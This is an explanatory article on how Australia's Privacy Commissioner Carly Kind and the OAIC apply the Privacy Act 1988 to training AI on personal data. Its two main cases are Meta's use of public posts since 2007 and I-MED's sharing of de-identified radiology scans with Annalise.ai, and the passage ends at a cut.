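# Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, on training AI with Australians' personal data

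## Carly Kind's office and the privacy law it applies

Carly Kind is Australia's Privacy Commissioner, the official who oversees how federal agencies and most larger companies handle personal data. Her five-year term began on 26 February 2024. She has made AI one of her regulatory priorities, and much of that work concerns when a company may use information about Australians to train a model. She applies the Privacy Act 1988, a general law on personal information that has no separate rules for AI.

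Kind came to the post from outside the Australian public service, where most of her predecessors had spent their careers. According to Ryan Cropp (2024) in *Straight-shooting Australian enforcer wants to put privacy on the map*, a profile for the legal news service MLex, she worked on Indigenous legal cases in Queensland early in her career, then moved to Europe and into human rights law. At Privacy International, a campaign group in London, she helped bring a case against the British intelligence services that led to an overhaul of the country's surveillance rules. She later became the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI.

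Kind is one of three commissioners at the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator of privacy and freedom of information. The office takes complaints, investigates, and publishes guidance on how it interprets the law. In *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments*, Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, presented her appointment as the return of a standalone privacy post that the previous government had abolished.

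### Who comes under the Act

The Privacy Act covers Australian Government agencies and organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. It also covers private health service providers of any size. The OAIC's *Rights and responsibilities* lists gyms and child care centres among these providers, along with private hospitals and pharmacists. The Act does not cover state public hospitals, most universities or registered political parties. A private radiology chain that wants to train a model on its scans must therefore follow the Act, while a state hospital with similar scans follows state law.

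Most other businesses below the A$3 million threshold are exempt, but a small business loses the exemption if it trades in personal information, as the OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts* (2022) explains. Paying someone else to collect such information counts as trading, unless the people concerned consent or legislation provides for it. A small AI start-up that buys a dataset about identifiable people would therefore probably come under the Act, though it might not if it got the same material free by scraping (automatically copying data from websites).

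Many large developers are foreign. The Act applies to them if they carry on business in Australia. It does not define that phrase, and courts apply it to the facts of each case. A company can meet the test without an office in the country, but a website that Australians can merely open is not enough. In the OAIC's view, a company whose business is providing digital platform services to Australians will generally meet it. Until 13 December 2022, the company also had to have collected or held personal information in Australia. Parliament repealed that condition, so for conduct after that date the Act can apply to a foreign company regardless of where it collected or stored the data.

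### What counts as personal information

Personal information is information or an opinion about an identified person, or about someone who is reasonably identifiable. It includes names, contact details and photographs in which others can recognise the subject. A detail that doesn't identify anyone by itself may become personal information once a developer combines it with other information, so the OAIC tells developers to look at a dataset as a whole, including the metadata and any labels that annotators have added. False information also counts, such as a criminal record that a chatbot makes up for a real person.

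Sensitive information is personal information that receives stricter protection. It includes health and genetic information, some biometric data, and information about matters such as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Information can also be sensitive because of what it clearly implies. The OAIC gives the example of social media profile pictures sharp enough for a viewer to recognise the people in them and infer their race or a medical condition. On that reading, many ordinary image collections contain sensitive information, even if the developer has no interest in it.

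Information stops being personal information once no person is reasonably identifiable from it. The Act's rules on handling personal information then no longer apply, which gives developers a reason to de-identify it.

### The principles that matter for training

The Act's working rules are the numbered Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). In October 2024 the OAIC published guidance for developers of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other media), focused mainly on five of the APPs. The guidance is the regulator's interpretation and not itself law. It separates what developers must do from what the office recommends.

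APP 1 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that keep it within the other principles, and to publish a clear and current privacy policy. A developer that trains models on personal information will generally have to say so in its policy, and explain how it obtained the data and how people can see and correct what it holds about them. The OAIC also recommends a privacy impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects on people's privacy, before work starts. It concedes that this is hard for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not know how the model will be used, and suggests that developers keep revising the assessment as they learn more. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also explain certain automated decisions, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, but that duty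 concerns using software to make or inform decisions about people, not training the software.

APP 3 governs the collection of personal information. An organisation may collect only the personal information it reasonably needs, by lawful and fair means, and directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. For sensitive information, it generally needs consent as well. Scraping is hard to reconcile with several of these conditions. The OAIC considers it generally covert, because the people concerned do not know about it, and covert collection is usually unfair. The office does not call all scraping unlawful, since fairness depends on factors such as how sensitive the information is, what people would expect, and whether the person or someone else put it online. But it firmly rejects the assumption that anything public is available for training. A developer that collects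 sensitive information without consent or an applicable exception must delete it.

APP 5 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to tell people what it is collecting and why, at or before the time of collection or as soon as practicable afterwards. A line in the privacy policy is not usually enough. An organisation that scrapes the web has no contact details for most of the people in the data, so the OAIC accepts that a public notice may be a substitute. It wants the notice to describe the kinds of website scraped and, if possible, to list the domain names.

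APP 6 governs the use and disclosure of personal information, and it matters most to a company that already holds a lot of customer data. The company may use personal information for the purpose for which it was collected, but needs consent or an exception for any other purpose.

Under APP 10, an organisation must take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. For a developer, what counts as reasonable depends on the model's purpose. The OAIC contrasts a system that writes songs with one that summarises insurance claims for an assessor, where an error about a claimant could do real damage. If the developer intends the output only as a probabilistic guess, complete accuracy may not be necessary, but the developer must then make that limit clear to users.

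### Purpose and consent

The primary purpose is the specific function or activity for which an organisation collected the information. Any other purpose is secondary. If a customer gives a bank their name and address when writing about a fee, the bank's primary purpose in collecting those details is to answer the query. If the bank years later gives its old customer queries to a developer to adapt a language model for its chatbot, that is a secondary purpose, even though both uses relate to customer service.

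In this example, from the OAIC's October 2024 guidance, the bank should first check whether it can remove the identifying details. If it cannot, it needs the customers' consent or an exception. The exception companies most often have in mind covers a secondary use that the person would reasonably expect and that is related to the primary purpose, or directly related if the information is sensitive. Most of the argument over training on old data, including Meta's use of Australians' public posts, depends on the limits of this exception.

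Consent may be express or implied, and in either form it has four elements:

- the person is adequately informed before giving it;
- the person gives it voluntarily;
- it is current and specific;
- the person has the capacity to understand and communicate it.

The first of these is especially hard to meet when training AI, because few people could describe what happens to their words when a developer trains a model on them. The requirement that consent be specific is also hard to meet. In the OAIC's view, a customer who once agreed to a company's privacy policy as a whole has not consented to training.

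The OAIC accepts an opt-out as a sign of consent only in limited circumstances, because a person who doesn't object may never have seen the option. A company has a stronger case if it presented the choice prominently, kept it separate from other requests and made it easy to exercise. For sensitive information, it should generally get express consent. People may also withdraw consent at any time, after which the company can no longer rely on it for future uses. Withdrawal is harder to apply to a model that has already learned from the data, and in its October 2024 guidance the OAIC only advises developers to plan for it in their design and record-keeping.

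### From inquiry to penalty

Under the Act, a breach of an APP in relation to someone's personal information is an "interference with privacy". The OAIC learns of suspected interferences through complaints, informants, other regulators and the press. Its staff weigh how serious an allegation is and how likely it is to be accurate, according to *Chapter 2 Commissioner initiated investigations and referrals*, part of the office's enforcement manual. If an allegation is serious and likely to be accurate, they begin preliminary inquiries. If it seems accurate but less serious, they typically send the company a letter with general guidance.

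Section 42(2) of the *Privacy Act 1988*, available online from AustLII, allows the Commissioner to make preliminary inquiries of "any person" on her own initiative, but only to decide whether to investigate. These inquiries cannot end in a finding that a company broke the law, and closing them does not mean she found that it complied. Kind made this clear in July 2025, when she closed her inquiries into the radiology company I-MED. The OAIC says in its report on the case that the report should not be taken as an endorsement of I-MED's practices or an assurance of its broader compliance, and Kind kept the option of investigating later.

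She publishes some of these reports anyway. LSJ's *What keeps organisations out of the Privacy Commissioner's sights*, an article for lawyers, treats the ones on I-MED and the airline Qantas as a practical blueprint, because formal decisions mostly show companies what not to do. That seems a fair use of the reports, as long as companies don't assume that copying the blueprint makes them immune.

The next step is an investigation under section 40(2), which the Commissioner may open if an act or practice *may* be an interference with privacy or a breach of APP 1, and she thinks an investigation is desirable. That threshold is low, and opening an investigation doesn't prove that the company did anything wrong. An investigation gives her stronger powers, because section 44 lets her compel people to hand over documents or give evidence. She can also drop the case, which may mean that she found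 no breach, that the breach was trivial, or that the company had already fixed it. Without making a formal decision, she can send a warning letter or accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a promise that she can take to court if the company breaks it.

A determination under section 52 is the first point at which the Commissioner formally decides whether a company interfered with anyone's privacy. She publishes her reasons and can direct the company to take particular steps, but a determination lacks the force of a court judgment. Global Compliance News' *Administrative Remedies*, a guide for businesses, notes that determinations are not conclusive between the parties and that the Commissioner must go to court to enforce one that began with her own investigation. A company can also seek review. The office's determination of 1 April 2026 on IRE Pty Ltd is before the Administrative Review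 Tribunal, and the OAIC's *Chapter 3 APP 3 Collection of solicited personal information* (2026) cautions that one of the office's positions on collection is unsettled until the tribunal rules.

The Commissioner must apply to a court for the heavy penalties. For a serious interference with privacy, the maximum for a company is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, a sum based on turnover (Piper Alderman, *Overhaul of Privacy Act strengthens penalties and gives Information Commissioner greater powers*). To judge seriousness, the court may consider the sensitivity of the information, the number of people affected and the consequences for them, as the law firm Hall & Wilcox explains in *Privacy Awareness Week*. A middle tier of penalties now covers interferences that are not serious. For certain lesser breaches, the office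 can issue infringement and compliance notices itself. The OAIC (2026) announced the first of these notices on 3 December 2026.

Court cases also matter to Kind because judges can settle what the Act means for everyone. She told Cropp that test cases are the way to advance the law in the digital realm, but that they are expensive and hard to justify on a tight budget when the office might lose. That probably helps explain why so much of her position on AI training is in guidance and reports on closed inquiries, where no judge has tested it.

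In her foreword to the I-MED report, Kind wrote that existing law applies to AI, and that her office had been "unequivocal" that developers must comply with the Privacy Act when they collect, use or disclose personal information to train a model, as they must for any other use of that information. If there is any doubt whether the Act covers a particular activity, the OAIC advises developers to assume that it does. Kind also acknowledged in the foreword a live debate about how Australia should regulate AI, and the government has since put draft privacy reforms out for consultation.

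## When a company may train AI on posts it already holds

On 11 September 2024, executives from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told a Senate committee that the company had trained AI on Australians' public posts and photos from as far back as 2007. The OAIC published its guidance for developers on 21 October. One of the worked examples closely resembles Meta's case but does not name the company.

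### Meta's evidence to the Senate

In March 2024 the Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. Its chair, Labor senator Tony Sheldon, later asked Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, whether the company had used Australian posts going back to 2007 in its AI products. According to YourLifeChoices' *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public data*, she answered "we have not done that". Greens senator David Shoebridge then said Meta had taken the photos and text from every public post since 2007 unless the user had consciously made it private, and Claybaugh replied "Correct".

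She said that Meta did not use data from the accounts of people under 18. But under questioning she accepted that Meta did use photos of children if adults had posted them publicly, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*. The exclusion therefore depends on who owns the account, so it does not protect a toddler whose photos are in a parent's public album.

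Australians could keep their posts out of training only by hiding them from public view. Meta offered users in Europe an opt-out, but Claybaugh said this was specific to Europe and that the law there was not settled. Meta's representatives also told the senators that Australian law did not require a blanket opt-out, as InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI* reported. The Privacy Act contains no separate right to opt out of AI training, but a company that has neither consent nor an exception may still breach APP 6, the principle on using and disclosing personal information.

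Some press coverage got the dates wrong. The oldest posts Meta used to train its AI date from 2007, but *Meta admits to collecting Australians' data* (Muscat, 2024) gives that as the year training began. Meta said in 2023 that it was already training generative models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* notes that these included posts by Australians, contrary to reports that Meta would start using Australian content only in late June 2024.

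Meta's defence was mostly about the quality of its models. One representative called it "incredibly helpful" to have a lot of Australian data, according to InDaily Queensland's *Facebook, Instagram admit they've been stealing Aussie content to 'train AI tools'* (2024). Simon Milner, Meta's vice-president of public policy for Asia Pacific, argued that more local information could reduce bias. This is a reasonable argument for wanting the data, since a model trained on little Australian writing will probably work less well for Australians. But it is barely relevant to APP 6, because a better model doesn't change what people expected when they posted.

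Milner also conceded that Meta's privacy policy, at 20,000 words, was onerous for users, but he said a compulsory opt-in "at all times" would be extremely annoying for most people. That may be true of constant requests for permission, but it is a weaker objection to asking once, and it doesn't explain why Meta could offer an opt-out to Europeans and not to Australians.

### The committee's report

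Meta also answered questions in writing. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* lists two sets of answers received on 18 September 2024 and a third on 24 October. The committee's final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), described Meta's responses as opaque. Meta confirmed the use of public content since 2007 but did not say whether it had also used messages from Messenger and WhatsApp, or photos that people had posted as children and left public after turning 18.

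The committee also wrote that Meta had not answered whether it used children's photos from adults' accounts, which seems to conflict with what Claybaugh accepted at the hearing. The passage is about Meta's written answers, so the company probably never confirmed in writing what she had said at the hearing.

Claybaugh was also asked whether someone using Facebook in 2007 could have knowingly consented to the training of a technology that would not exist for over a decade. She said she couldn't speak to what people did or did not know. The committee asked in writing how such consent could be possible, and Meta did not answer that question.

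Meta, Amazon and Google pointed to their privacy policies and terms of use to justify training on some user data. In response, the committee cited a study's estimate that an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encounter. It criticised the "non-consensual scraping of personal and private information" and recommended that the government explicitly list general-purpose AI models as high-risk in new AI legislation. These conclusions were political, and the committee had no power to decide whether Meta had breached the Privacy Act. Sheldon seemed to leave that question open at the time of the hearing, when he said that if privacy law allowed the practice, it needed to change.

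### Scraping and reuse

Shoebridge and much of the press called Meta's practice scraping. The word matters legally because a developer that copies data from other people's websites is collecting it, so APP 3 applies. Meta already held its users' posts, so the main question for those posts is whether it could put them to a new use, which APP 6 governs.

However, Meta told the committee that it also trains on publicly available information, and that website owners can block its crawlers with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. This gives control to the site's owner, who is often not the person described on the site. In its October 2024 guidance, the OAIC warns developers not to treat a website's failure to block scraping as implied consent. Developers need actual consent for photographs that reveal race or health, unless an exception applies.

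The OAIC judges whether scraping is fair by considering factors including the model's purpose, the risk of harm, and what the developer does to limit the effects on privacy, such as letting people have their information deleted. It suggests excluding some sources, and the first it names is public social media profiles.

These rules also apply to a developer that acquires a ready-made dataset, since obtaining personal information from someone else counts as collecting it. The office recommends asking the supplier where the data came from and what it told people, and getting a contractual assurance that supplying the data for training complies with the Act. With a free collection of crawled web pages, there may be no one to negotiate with, so the developer has to judge from whatever documentation exists. It may have to delete sensitive information and delete or de-identify other personal information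 before training.

A social media company might try to avoid APP 6 by arguing that it does not "hold" public posts. An organisation holds personal information if it possesses or controls a record containing it, and the Act's definition of a record excludes generally available publications. The OAIC says that whether a website counts as such a publication depends on the nature of the information, the site's prominence, and how likely and how easy access is. Being open to anyone is not enough by itself. A family photo on an obscure public profile fits the exclusion poorly, though a politician's widely read page might fit it better.

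### How the APP 6 test works

The company first identifies the primary purpose for which it collected the information. The OAIC says a social media company's primary purpose is to provide that particular service, even if the company had other purposes in mind at the time. On this view, Meta could not use broad wording in its old terms to make AI training a primary purpose for collecting a 2007 holiday photo. Training is a secondary purpose, so Meta needs consent or an exception.

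The OAIC suggests that a developer seeking consent tell people what the model does, what kinds of personal information go into it, and how the developer uses that information at each stage. Users in 2007 received no such explanation, and it's hard to see how they could have given specific consent to a use that did not yet exist.

Without consent, a company will usually turn to the reasonable expectations exception. It must satisfy both parts, expectation and relatedness.

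Expectations are judged objectively, by what a reasonable, properly informed person would expect in the circumstances. Neither a particular user's failure to object nor users' shock at finding out is decisive by itself. Relevant factors include whether the company's privacy policy or collection notice mentioned AI training when it collected the information, and whether the new use was a well-understood internal business practice at the time. A notice should mention AI training explicitly, because the OAIC considers a vague purpose such as "research" inadequate.

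In the OAIC's view, a new policy or notice is generally not enough by itself to make AI training an expected use of information collected earlier for something else. The OAIC accepts that expectations may shift over time and that later notices may count for something, but it gives particular weight to the time of collection, because that is when the primary purpose is set. This position makes sense because otherwise a company could collect information for a narrow purpose and widen that purpose years later by editing its own policy, and someone who abandoned their account in 2012 would probably never see the change.

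A company may therefore be allowed to train AI on some of an account's posts but not others. A person who posts publicly today, after a clear notice about training, has less reason to be surprised than someone who posted in 2007. Meta's 2023 statement might help it justify training on some newer posts, if users saw that statement or a similar one.

The second part of the exception requires more than a tenuous link between the new purpose and the original one. For sensitive information the link must be direct, meaning the two purposes are closely associated. The OAIC thinks a company will find it difficult to show a direct link if it collected information to provide a service and then trains a model that it sells outside that service. Training that improves the service itself is easier to defend.

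### Old posts and new prompts

The OAIC applies the test to an imaginary social media company that has collected users' posts since 2010 to run its platform. In 2024 the company decides to train a large language model (a system that generates text) on those posts and license the model to others. It updates its privacy policy and goes ahead. The OAIC says this would not be permitted where the link to the original purpose is too tenuous and people would not have expected the use. This answer is conditional, but the example leaves little doubt that the office would decide against the company.

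The OAIC reaches nearly the opposite result for a developer that runs a public chatbot and wants to train later versions on people's prompts. A sentence above the input box tells users that their conversations will help retrain the model, and the privacy policy gives the details. The OAIC considers this use likely to be within users' reasonable expectations, because they know about it before they type anything and the training improves the product they are using.

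| | Social media example | Chatbot example | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Posts since 2010 | Prompts and responses | Public posts and photos since 2007, from adults' accounts |
| Original purpose | Running the platform | Answering prompts | Running Facebook and Instagram |
| Information for users | Policy update in 2024, after they had posted | Clear sentence before they type | Privacy policy and terms, plus a public statement in 2023 |
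| Use of the model | Licensing to others | Improving the same chatbot | Llama, an open model, and Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps |
| OAIC's view | Not permitted on these facts if the link is too tenuous and the use unexpected | Likely within expectations | No known published finding |

Meta's position looks worse than the imaginary company's on timing, since its oldest posts are three years older. Many of its photos probably reveal race or health, so Meta would also have to show a direct relationship between running a social network and training a generative model. Using children's photos is even harder to justify, because the exception depends on what the person in the picture would expect, and a parent's decision to make an album public is weak evidence of that.

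Meta has a better argument about how its models are used. The imaginary company licenses its model to others, while Meta AI is part of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, so Meta could argue that at least some of the training improved the services people had signed up for. That argument is harder to make for Llama, which Meta makes available for others to build on. Meta also used only posts that anyone could see. But the OAIC's view on scraping is that people who publish something themselves may still not expect a developer to train on it, and the same reasoning seems to apply here. Even if the training were related enough, Meta would still have to show that people expected it when they posted, which looks very difficult for the older posts.

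The chatbot example has a gap too, because the OAIC considers only the expectations of users. If a user asks about a friend's illness, the friend hasn't seen the notice that the user saw, so the OAIC's reasoning doesn't easily extend to other people who appear in prompts.

### Consent, an opt-out, or both

The guidance is inconsistent on what a company should do if it can't rely on reasonable expectations. The OAIC refers to seeking consent "and/or" offering an opt-out in the main takeaways, the practical steps and the final checklist, but it tells developers to seek consent "and" offer an opt-out in the quick reference guide and the practical tips. The difference is large for a company with millions of old accounts, because it can use the data of everyone who does nothing if an opt-out is enough, but generally can't if it also needs consent.

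The worked examples point towards the looser reading. The bank with old customer queries complies by informing current and former customers, letting them opt out, updating its policy, and agreeing safeguards with the developer. The social media company could de-identify the posts or "seek consent", which the OAIC illustrates as informing users and giving them an easy way, and enough time, to remove their posts. This is an opt-out in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the office's general reluctance to treat silence as consent.

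An opt-out has no legal effect of its own under the Act. It could support an argument for implied consent, or help show that people who had been given a clear explanation came to expect the new use. The OAIC doesn't explain which of these it has in mind. A court or tribunal could take a stricter or more permissive view than the OAIC.

Even on the permissive reading, the practice Meta described in September 2024 seems to fall short. The OAIC wants companies that offer an opt-out to give people enough information about the intended use and enough time to act on it. Australians could make their old posts private, but only if they knew about the training and were willing to lose the audience for those posts.

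### The OAIC and Meta

The OAIC reportedly asked Meta for a meeting in June 2024, about three months before the Senate hearing. It does not appear to have published any finding since then on whether Meta's AI training complied with the Privacy Act.

The list of contents for the OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefs from November 2025 for Senate estimates (hearings at which senators question officials), shows no sign of a case against Meta over AI. Only one of the 26 titles names Meta, and it is about an enforceable undertaking. This is most likely the December 2024 settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. The folder also has a general brief on AI and another on significant investigations, so the titles alone can't rule out unpublicised work on such a case.

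The folder also shows that Kind could not decide alone to pursue a large case against Meta. The office's Regulatory Board, which the Information Commissioner chairs, decides on major actions such as penalty proceedings and on investigations that would take a lot of resources.

Meta may have changed its position on an Australian opt-out since September 2024. If so, that could help people keep their posts out of future models. It would do much less about models Meta has already trained, because the OAIC's guidance calls for people to have a chance to opt out, and time to do so, before the company uses their data.

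## De-identification and the I-MED medical images

APP 6 covers only personal information, so a company can avoid its test by de-identifying data before anyone trains AI on it. I-MED Radiology Network, Australia's largest radiology chain, relied on this when it gave patients' scans to an AI developer. Kind accepted I-MED's position in July 2025, after inquiries that did not answer some of the harder questions.

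### From joint venture to inquiry

I-MED runs 250 clinics and carries out more than six million procedures a year. In 2019 it partnered with Harrison.ai, a Sydney company founded a year earlier by brothers Aengus and Dimitry Tran. The two companies created Annalise.ai to build software that helps radiologists read scans. I-MED announced at the time that the venture would train its models on millions of "anonymised" images, but few patients are likely to have seen the announcement.

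Information Age reported that the chest X-ray tool can identify up to 124 findings and that Harrison.ai says it trained the tool on 782,000 studies from three continents. The tool has been on Australia's register of medical devices since September 2020, but registration did not settle the privacy question. The TGA's *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a brief from the medical device regulator to the health minister, states that device law has no requirements on how developers source or share data.

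On 19 September 2024 the news site Crikey reported that I-MED had handed over patients' scans for AI training, with no public sign that the patients had consented. The OAIC began preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai the next day and continued them until 7 April 2025. Kind published her report on 31 July.

According to the OAIC, I-MED shared fewer than 30 million patient studies, and a similar volume of diagnostic reports, between April 2020 and January 2022. Early coverage had put the number of scans in the hundreds of thousands. A study is one complete imaging session and may contain several images. If the total was close to 30 million, most of the scans were probably taken before the sharing began, since I-MED would need about five years at its current rate to produce that many. I-MED did not notify the patients or ask for their consent.

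### The "very low" risk test

If the scans were still personal information when I-MED shared them, the company needed an exception to APP 6, because it had no consent. In *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*, the Australian academics Carter and Prictor (2024) thought it "a stretch" to say that patients would reasonably have expected the disclosure. But APP 6 did not apply to the sharing if no patient was reasonably identifiable in the material that Annalise.ai received. I-MED argued that none was, and the case depended on whether that was correct.

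Under the OAIC's *De-identification and the Privacy Act* (2018), information is de-identified if the risk of re-identification is "very low" in the setting where people will have access to it. The office also describes this as "no reasonable likelihood" of re-identification, so the risk does not have to be zero. A patient is generally not reasonably identifiable if identifying them is technically possible but so impractical that it will almost certainly never happen. The assessment therefore depends on the cost and difficulty of identifying someone, and on what other information the recipient can get.

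The same data can be personal information in one organisation and de-identified in another. In the OAIC's example, a schoolteacher could not identify someone from a driver's licence number, but staff at the licensing registry could. I-MED kept its original records, so it could presumably still trace many of the scans to patients, but Kind had to decide whether Annalise.ai could.

At a minimum, a company must apply the "motivated intruder" test, which is whether a reasonably competent person with access to the data, the internet and public documents, but no specialist skills, could identify someone. This seems too weak for data that goes to an AI company, because AI companies employ specialists. The OAIC does advise companies to also consider whether experts could identify someone where the context calls for it, and requires this for public releases.

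### One record, step by step

Suppose a 97-year-old woman called Margaret Doyle had a chest X-ray at an I-MED clinic on 3 March 2020. The example is invented, but the six steps are the ones the OAIC lists.

| Step | Doyle's record before | Doyle's record after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Among I-MED's other patient data | In a separate dataset |
| Text recognition | Words on the image exist only as pixels | Software has read the words |
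| Hashing | Patient number, name, address and mobile number | Strings of characters in their place |
| Date shifting | 3 March 2020 | 19 August 2018 |
| Grouping of outliers | Aged 97 | Aged 90 or over |
| Redaction | "DOYLE M" in a corner of the X-ray | Blank space |

Hashing uses a mathematical function to turn text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, so a developer can see that two X-rays belong to one patient without seeing who the patient is. I-MED used two hashing techniques, apparently one for unique identifiers such as patient numbers and another for names and contact details. It shifted each date at random within a set number of years, and it redacted any text inside the image or within 10% of its edge.

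Text on images is a known hazard. In 2017 Google cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before it was due, after the US National Institutes of Health warned that they still contained personal information (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*).

None of the six steps changes how Doyle's ribs, heart or lungs look in the images. Changing them much would spoil the data, because the model has to learn from the anatomy.

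I-MED therefore also relied on a contract. It barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai also had to store the data securely and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. In what the OAIC calls "a very small number of instances", the de-identification process failed and Annalise.ai did receive personal information. Annalise.ai reported these instances, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC says this was done "in both cases", which suggests that there were only two. *De-identified data and AI*, a commentary by the law firm Corrs, treats the contract as crucial to catching these errors.

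OAIC staff reviewed samples of scans and other patient data from I-MED and Annalise.ai and found no identifiable personal information. They also found that I-MED followed many practices endorsed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kind concluded that I-MED could not entirely remove the risk of re-identification but had made it low enough. Her conclusion is weaker than Harrison.ai's September 2024 statement that the data "cannot be re-identified".

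Kind declined to endorse I-MED's practices and can still investigate, so InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* overstates the result by reporting that the inquiry cleared I-MED of wrongdoing. The OAIC did not compel anyone to produce documents.

### The evidence behind the finding

Kind relied on what the companies told her office and on the samples they provided. The OAIC does not say how many samples its staff saw or who chose them. If de-identification had failed for one study in 100,000, up to 300 studies would have contained personal information, and a small sample would almost certainly have missed them all.

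A clean sample is also weak evidence that no one could match an apparently anonymous scan to a person. The OAIC does not describe any attempt by its staff or an outside expert to do this, though in its 2018 guide it told companies that they may need an expert assessment and mentioned penetration testing as one method.

The best reply is that Kind only had to decide whether to investigate. She had evidence of a documented process, a restrictive contract and a recipient that had reported its supplier's mistakes, and no evidence that anyone had re-identified a patient. That seems enough to justify closing the inquiries. It is a weaker reason to present the case to other companies as an example of good practice, because they may copy the six steps without knowing how well they resist an attack.

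Anyone who knows the hashing function can usually work out a mobile number from its hash. Most Australian mobile numbers consist of 04 followed by eight digits, which leaves 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all to find the one that matches the string in Doyle's record. Names are also easy to guess from lists. I-MED could have prevented this by mixing a secret key into the function and keeping the key from Annalise.ai, but the OAIC does not say whether it did. The office noted in its 2018 guide that hashing obscures an identifier but does not remove it. The contract banned Annalise.ai from trying to re-identify patients, which helps if the company complies but much less if someone steals the data.

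### Matching scans to people

Researchers have shown that a medical image can identify a patient even after names are removed. Packhäuser and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train a neural network to determine whether two X-rays came from the same person. They then tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients it had not seen in training, and it was right 95.55% of the time. A version of the network still recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart, and the shape of the lungs and ribs seemed to matter most to its decisions.

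An attacker would need an X-ray that already had Doyle's name on it, perhaps from a hospital or an insurer. Matching it to the Annalise.ai data could reveal the diagnostic report for that scan. If her hashed patient number was the same throughout the data, the match could also reveal her other scans and reports.

False matches make this harder than you would expect from the accuracy figure. The network wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs that came from different patients, or 1.8%. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with 782,000 others would produce about 14,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In the researchers' retrieval test, the top-ranked image came from the right patient 99.6% of the time. But that test used a far smaller collection, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on one the size of I-MED's.

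Head scans carry a different risk because software can reconstruct a face from them, so an attacker needs only a photograph to try to identify the person. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers matched brain scans to photographs with up to 98% accuracy using Microsoft's commercial face recognition service. Microsoft has since restricted the service.

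These experiments generally start with known people and look for them in a limited set of scans. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports speakers' view that it is much harder to start with one unknown scan and search the world's population for its owner. But the easier task is the relevant one for a patient whose ex-partner or employer wants to find their scan, because that person already knows who the patient is.

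Some organisations remove or blur the face before sharing head scans, with mixed results. In *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, researchers used face recognition to match defaced scans with the originals, and scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software still scored 0.94 on brain MRI after one defacing method, but only 0.59 after another. The OAIC does not list defacing among I-MED's steps. I-MED shared CT scans, but the OAIC does not say whether any showed heads.

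The techniques have also improved since I-MED stopped sharing data in 2022. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (2025) presents a single model that matches patients across many kinds of scan, and tests it on 11 datasets. Earlier systems typically handled one kind. In *MirrorNet*, Simkó (2026) trained a model to turn a cross-sectional scan into a recognisable likeness of the patient, and argues that the law should treat scans as biometric data. However, Simkó's headline figure measures error in the reconstructed image, not how often someone could use the likeness to identify the patient.

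Kind's finding can stand despite most of this research, because the legal test depends on who has the data. To identify patients, Annalise.ai would have needed to compare the images with named scans or photographs, which the contract forbade. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) treats linking two scans to one patient as a separate threat from identifying the patient. Only the second clearly makes someone identifiable under the Act.

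A radiologist also seems unlikely to recognise a patient by accident. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, asked radiologists to read ten chest X-rays and, at least a day later, showed them twelve more, half from patients they had already seen. The 33 readers in the main analysis recognised half of the repeat patients, but also mistook a fifth of the new patients for ones they had seen. They recalled a correct pseudonym or case number in 1.3% of examinations. The study did not test software, which is much better than people at recognising patients from their X-rays.

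In *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, by the consumer group CHOICE, an OAIC spokesperson said of I-MED that data de-identified under strict controls may not be de-identified if someone releases it publicly. In 2016, for example, the federal health department published "de-identified" billing records for about 10% of Australians, and University of Melbourne researchers later re-identified patients in them, as the privacy blogger Dissent (2018) reported in *De-identification of Data and Privacy*.

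The controls must stay in place for as long as the data exists. The OAIC does not say whether Annalise.ai still has the scans or had to delete them. Harrison.ai now owns Annalise.ai outright, and a change of owner can bring new staff, new systems and new datasets to compare with the scans. Elizabeth Tydd, the Information Commissioner and head of the OAIC, used the I-MED report as a case study in a speech three months after its release. In that speech, *National Health Information Management Conference 2025 keynote* (Tydd, 2025), she also warned that de-identification is not "a fixed or end state" and that organisations must regularly reassess the risk.

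The trained model could also leak patient data. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a hypothetical image generator that produces a near-copy of one patient's brain scan in response to an ordinary request. The Annalise.ai chest tool flags findings and doesn't generate images, so this risk is probably small. A company that used I-MED's approach to train an image generator would have to take it more seriously.

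### What allowed I-MED to de-identify the scans

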